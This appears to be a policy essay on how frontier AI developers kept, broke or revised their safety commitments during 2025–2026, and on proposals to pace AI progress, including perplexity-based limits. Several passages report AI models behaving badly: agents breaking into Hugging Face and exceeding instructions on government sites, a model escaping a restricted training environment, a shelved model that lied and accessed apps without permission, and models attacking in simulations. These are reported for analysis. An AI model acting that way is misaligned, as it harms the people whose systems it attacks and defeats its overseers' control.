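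Companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic earned a B+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-. They did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none scored above a D+. The reviewers also complained that the safety frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. This agrees with Stelling and colleagues, but it isn't fully independent, since the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

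Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The institute assumes their official reports are truthful because it can't verify them, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, but Anthropic's status is based on its answer to the survey. The institute didn't try to assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

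Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition, including OpenAI's, which went from C+ to C. OpenAI missed another C+ by only 0.02, and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, so its lower grade may mean very little. The reviewers were more worried that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

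### Which promises companies keep

Companies have generally kept promises to join a body, adopt a common standard or publish a description of their product. These steps take little effort, and customers and officials can see them. Companies have shown much less evidence of testing models against every listed danger, defining unacceptable risk, or giving someone independent the power to object. But researchers who rely on public documents will find more evidence that companies kept the visible promises, so part of this pattern may come from the method.

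The White House promise on public reporting allows a fairer comparison, because here companies promised to publish. Wang and colleagues scored its seven parts separately. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, 15 listed inappropriate uses, and 12 reported limitations. Only seven discussed societal risks, five reported safety evaluations, and five gave the results of adversarial testing. Describing what a model can do helps to sell it, and listing inappropriate uses protects the seller from blame, while test results might put customers off. Test results also cost more to produce, so it's hard to tell whether expense or embarrassment held companies back.

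Newer evidence is consistent with this. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* uses more than 150 documents to review what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. The Partnership, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found, measured progress against its own guidance rather than the companies' pledges. It found that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field had made limited progress.

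Companies disclose more about how people use AI than about the harm it causes, partly because a company that runs its own service already collects usage data. Usage figures also make good publicity, unlike a list of incidents. According to the Partnership on AI, the public now has more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but still can't tell how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies do report child sexual abuse material, as US law requires, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

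## Whether a company keeps a limit that costs it money

Most of the promises that companies can show they kept cost them little. Keeping a promise is a harder test when it means giving up a launch, a large customer or a lead over a rival. Nearly all the documented cases of this kind date from 2025 and 2026.

A company breaks its promise only if it does something the text forbids, though critics tend to call every disappointing case a broken promise. If the company changes the text first and announces the change, it has revised the promise rather than broken it, which may be just as bad for safety. If the text is loose enough, the company can do as it likes without breaking or revising the promise.

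Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group, the Midas Project, who says the law demands little because a company picks its own plan and can change it "as needed", as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. This gives companies a legal reason to revise a promise rather than break it, and a reason to keep it loose from the start.

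### xAI, Google and the risk of being specific

The clearest breach is probably xAI's. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, after an earlier draft that was largely placeholders. The framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

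xAI explained that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own than with one that only talks. xAI could also have written an exemption for coding models into a document it had finished a week before. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%, which could mean that xAI had started to take the rule seriously, or only that it had worked on the test.

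Outsiders could catch xAI only because it had committed to a number. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe unacceptable risk without a measurable condition, so outsiders can't catch the companies behind them in the same way. If critics punish xAI but not the companies with vaguer frameworks, developers will learn not to commit to numbers.

Google's promise is looser, so it is harder to tell whether the company kept it. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1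 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise.

### OpenAI and the meaning of its own rules

That same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it hoped would regain the lead from rivals such as Anthropic. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way, and "activating the associated safeguards". This was cautious, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

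The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of leaving out some of those safeguards. For models with High cyber ability, OpenAI's safety framework lists protections against the model deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these protections only for models that also have "long-range autonomy" (the ability to work alone for extended periods), which it judged GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

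Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who also follow AI policy closely, agreed with him, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project also noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

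If the critics are right, OpenAI breached its framework and perhaps SB 53, which Nolan says could bring fines in the millions of dollars. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If OpenAI is right, the rule depended on an ability that nobody could measure properly. Either way, OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that made it necessary, and a rule doesn't restrain a company much if the company can decide what the rule means on launch day.

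The argument came back in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework's highest level, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) asked OpenAI whether the models involved were Critical, and the company replied that it was conducting a thorough review. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, they met the threshold. He also conceded that the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and that those used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

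### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the most demanding promise of any frontier developer. It wrote that its original policy of September 2023 "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low and adds, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

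Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two texts in detail. The main differences are these.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Less careful rivals | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts lower, and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
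| Theft of models by states | A stronger security standard at higher capability levels | The same standard, as a recommendation to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Safety projects, reports and outside review, once AI can double the pace of progress |
| Reporting | No regular assessment of overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

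Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic will still delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. So it promises to wait only when it can do so without losing its place at the frontier. In game theory terms, it will hold back in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

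The old promise was getting close to costing Anthropic money. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old threshold for AI research. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It removed the threshold two weeks later. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version of the policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old version, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

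Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer conclude from them that the risk was low, but it couldn't conclude that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, since the think tank RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused anyway, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

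Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She also objects to the separate, much thinner document that Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. That document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's most detailed promises are not in the document it offered for legal enforcement.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, promising that "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy a model. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because it allows Anthropic to proceed with a model whose risks it considers significant if it explains why. But companies set their own thresholds under the Seoul text, so a critic would have trouble proving a breach even in this case.

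### Clauses about rivals

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Anthropic's first policy had allowed such an adjustment only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

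These clauses aren't necessarily loopholes, because they put in writing the threat of retaliation that helps sustain promises between companies that deal with each other repeatedly. Including one may also be more honest than making a promise the company would abandon under pressure anyway.

A developer that doesn't mind the threat can bring down the others' safeguards too. Suppose three developers protect similar models to levels of 8, 6 and 3 on some scale, and each may drop to the level of its least careful rival. All three can end up at 3 without breaking a promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also contains a clause that can raise safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to do so, but it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Expensive safeguards are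 therefore much less likely to spread than cheap ones.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to swap roles in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

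Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how the company had slowed down. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring of models in training, which took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and there is little reason to doubt it.

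But the slowdown was limited. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products, and some training of Astra continued under tighter security. Whether this counts as having "halted further development" depends on how one reads the framework, which OpenAI was by then rewriting. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first at the Critical level and says the company had significantly strengthened its protections.

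A second halt came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the halt to a separate incident five days earlier, in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

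Three days later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model should have been much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model scored poorly on alignment tests because it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

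The decision hurt OpenAI, which made it the day before its annual developer event. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. On the day of the event, Sam Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", the Associated Press reported.

However, OpenAI kept releasing other products. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI added always-on agents called "dots" on 29 September. The company also planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. Customers therefore got a successor between two and seven weeks after the shelved model's planned launch.

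A delay of that size matters in this industry, and OpenAI accepted it without waiting for a rival to do the same. That counts against the view that competition makes it impossible for one company to hold back alone. The delay is weaker evidence that companies keep their promises, because Jain's reasons concerned alignment tests, not one of the thresholds in the framework. OpenAI therefore seems to have used its judgement rather than followed a rule. It also had selfish reasons to hold back. Businesses are unlikely to want to pay for an agent that lies and opens apps without permission, and another incident so soon after Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and legislation.

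In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit and rejects the theory that it only wanted publicity, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson objects that a private company made the decision at all. OpenAI might choose well again, but Google, Meta and SpaceX, which are further behind, have strong incentives not to. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market even though the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

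### Releasing a model to fewer customers

A developer can also limit who gets a model. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra only to businesses, so that they had time to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Semafor compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, whose abilities regulators had scrutinized.

No threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required that restriction. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite removed earlier references to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore gave up some sales without having specifically promised to, within months of dropping its best-known promise.

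A restricted release costs less than a pause, since the developer can still charge the customers it lets in and use the model for its own research. Those customers may even welcome it, because they get better defences before attackers get better tools. But it does nothing about risks that arise inside the developer's own systems, where most of OpenAI's trouble began.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

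Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold is AI that could compress two years of progress, at the average speed of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April the company had clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity.

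Five days earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used a different baseline and a narrower measure than Anthropic did, so its finding doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, but the company had reason for concern.

Version 3.0 attaches substantial duties to this threshold:

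- Complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from staff and from the models themselves.
- Assess the models' behaviour systematically, and test whether the assessments would catch a deceptive model.
- Get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.
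- Publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Stopping is not among them. Anthropic would delay only if it had a clear lead or if all of its competitors at that level were demonstrably safe, and either would have been hard to argue in the month that OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Under the old policy, which Anthropic had replaced less than nine months before, it would have needed stronger safeguards for a model at this level or had to pause, unless it used the policy's footnote about rivals.

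The Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" eight days after the filing, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision, and by 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

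Anthropic had already answered the charge of racing in its February policy, arguing that the world would be less safe if careful developers fell behind and careless ones led. But every developer can say this about itself. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to stop. A company can also be more careful than its rivals without being safe. Anthropic had the best score in the Future of Life Institute's July index, but that score was a C+.

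### Whether revising a promise is a failure

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but later changed their minds. In their view, the company had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because a commitment that the company won't follow in practice misleads everyone who relies on it.

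Anthropic says it also considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet. It would then have kept its promise to pause and its reputation, but the promise would have meant nothing. Retreating from the promise openly is surely better than keeping it in this way.

A severe promise can also make a company less honest about its models. Suppose a developer isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold. If saying yes means a pause that costs 100, and wrongly saying no costs an average of 30 in fines and embarrassment, the developer will be tempted to say no. If saying yes costs only 10, for a report and an outside review, it has no reason to say no. Anthropic's announcement in November fits this account. The drawback of the lighter promise is that the company gives the public an honest warning about the model but keeps building it.

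One of Anthropic's board members, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, preferred flexible responses to tying the company "to the mast". People who call the revision a failure think this misses the purpose of a promise, which is to bind a company even when it later wants to change course. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits that reduced their returns.

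Williams and Freund accept part of this. They agree that under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger in a way that a Risk Report isn't. They also note that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that other developers will retreat from their own promises without publishing similar reports. If only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, they think the company should campaign harder for it.

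Both sides have a point, because people used the promise for different things. In February it became a more accurate forecast of what Anthropic would do, but it lost most of its value as a reason for anyone else to hold back or to postpone a law. Version 3.0 contains a standard that critics could apply to it. Anthropic says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but that commitment covers the new goals and not the old pause.

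One clear advantage of open revision over a secret breach is that rivals and officials learn of it at once, though not necessarily in time to act. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect, as it did in February. Arms control treaties commonly require a state to give several months' notice before it withdraws, and a developer that wanted others to rely on its promises could offer the same.

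## Whether rival developers can agree to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI both make their restraint depend partly on what their rivals do, so the natural remedy is for developers to slow down together. In September 2026, several developers' leaders said they wanted to do this. By early December, developers had published some closely guarded data, but no two had announced a limit that both would observe.

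### The calls of September 2026

Anthropic had already called for a slowdown or suspension in early June, and Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed and that he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026)).

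Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

That Saturday, 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was his alarm at the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

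Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
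2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm it, not that training should halt.

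Altman endorsed a slowdown in principle the same day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said OpenAI would also let evaluators in, the first of Amodei's steps. He welcomed federal safety standards but said the company needn't wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Musk's endorsement was "Dario is right." Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted Musk among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. That is a generous reading, because his statement did not commit his company to anything.

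More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. President Trump was unmoved, telling reporters on 13 September that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins."

### Perplexity as a limit

Developers can comply with an agreement to slow down only if it specifies what to measure. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wanted "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

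A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Suppose a model gives the two tokens in a test text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

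Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. For n tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

The loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, where lower is better. The first column of figures below comes from Pachocki's essay, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns follow from it if his logarithms are natural.

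| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what those further abilities will be. That is a reason to set a limit before a model reaches that range, but he left the choice of the first limit to the industry.

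Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on OpenAI's behalf on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His objection is hard to refute because the proposal doesn't tie the limits to a number or a milestone.

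Perplexity does have advantages. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became useless. A developer can also measure it on the raw model, before teaching the model to act as an agent. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to build limits around, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

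### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate and named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, and much of the recent progress came from this second stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5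 before the more capable o3.

Public data support Kaplan on this. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have constrained OpenAI until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, so such a limit would constrain OpenAI more now.

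Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. A developer could alter its training so that the raw model predicts text a little worse while the finished product is just as capable, and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

Even honest companies could report different losses per token for equally good models. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90, about equal to GPT-4's. If the other's cuts it into 125 tokens, the loss per token is 0.72, well below the level at which OpenAI's models began producing new mathematics. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic does use many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than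 they are. The two companies also test on different data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan says only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Evaluators could deal with much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to standardize the test procedure, because *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) shows that scores change with the length of the input and how the tester feeds it in.

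A shared test based on perplexity would still reward confidence as well as accuracy. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 51% on each of two yes-or-no questions, it gets both right and has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the right answers 99% and 40% gets one wrong but has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 1.59. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this problem in general and finds that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate model.

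Kaplan's last objection is that if companies limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

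These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had written "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan may disagree less than the headlines suggested.

### Other things to measure

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring capability after all training would close the gap that reinforcement learning opens, but METR researchers report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

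In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) instead propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They would exempt activities that use very little computing power.

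The limit would have to cover research as well as the final training run, because a company that gets better at training can make a stronger model with the same computing power. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

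### Catching breaches and bringing in everyone else

A promise between rivals holds more easily when they can detect a breach quickly. The main proposal for faster detection is Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have a badge and a company laptop and could see a training run while it was happening.

Rivals would still have to trust the evaluator's conclusions. When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research in October, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. That may be about the best an inspector can do without revealing a company's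 methods, but a suspicious rival might want more evidence.

Evaluators cannot help with a developer that never joins an agreement. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the 2026 White House accord, whose six signatories had already agreed to work on shared standards. This would bring in Google and Meta, but Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer are outside the accord. Anthropic favors a law, and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a government power to block unsafe ones.

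In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further in November and proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without people. He still rejected a complete pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### China

A slowdown confined to American companies can delay a dangerous ability only by the length of their lead over foreign developers. Suppose an American developer working at full speed would reach that ability in 12 months, and a Chinese developer six months behind would reach it in 18. If the American company halves its pace, it will need 24 months, but the Chinese company will still get there in 18, so the slowdown delays the ability's arrival by six months.

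If export controls on advanced chips also cut the Chinese company's pace by a third, it needs 27 months. The American company then gets there first, after 24 months, and the gain is a full year. This is why Amodei combines pacing with tight export controls. His case is stronger than the example suggests, because a company that learns by copying the leader will slow down when the leader does.

The other remedy is to bring China into the agreement. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Getting both countries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. However, an algorithm that doubles the value of a data centre is much easier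 to hide than missile silos, which satellites could count.

The US and Chinese governments' arrangements so far are modest. In September, when Trump hosted Xi Jinping, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit anyone's research. By 2 October, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

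### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise not to build a better product looks a lot like such an agreement. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

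European competition law is no more lenient. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement was secret and harmed the public, so it isn't a close match for an open agreement on safety. But companies can clearly break the law by agreeing to hold back technology, even if they never discuss prices.

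Rival developers have several possible ways around the antitrust problem. Congress could pass an exemption. Companies could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge their plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow one a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. All of these need the federal government's help, which Amodei acknowledges when he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

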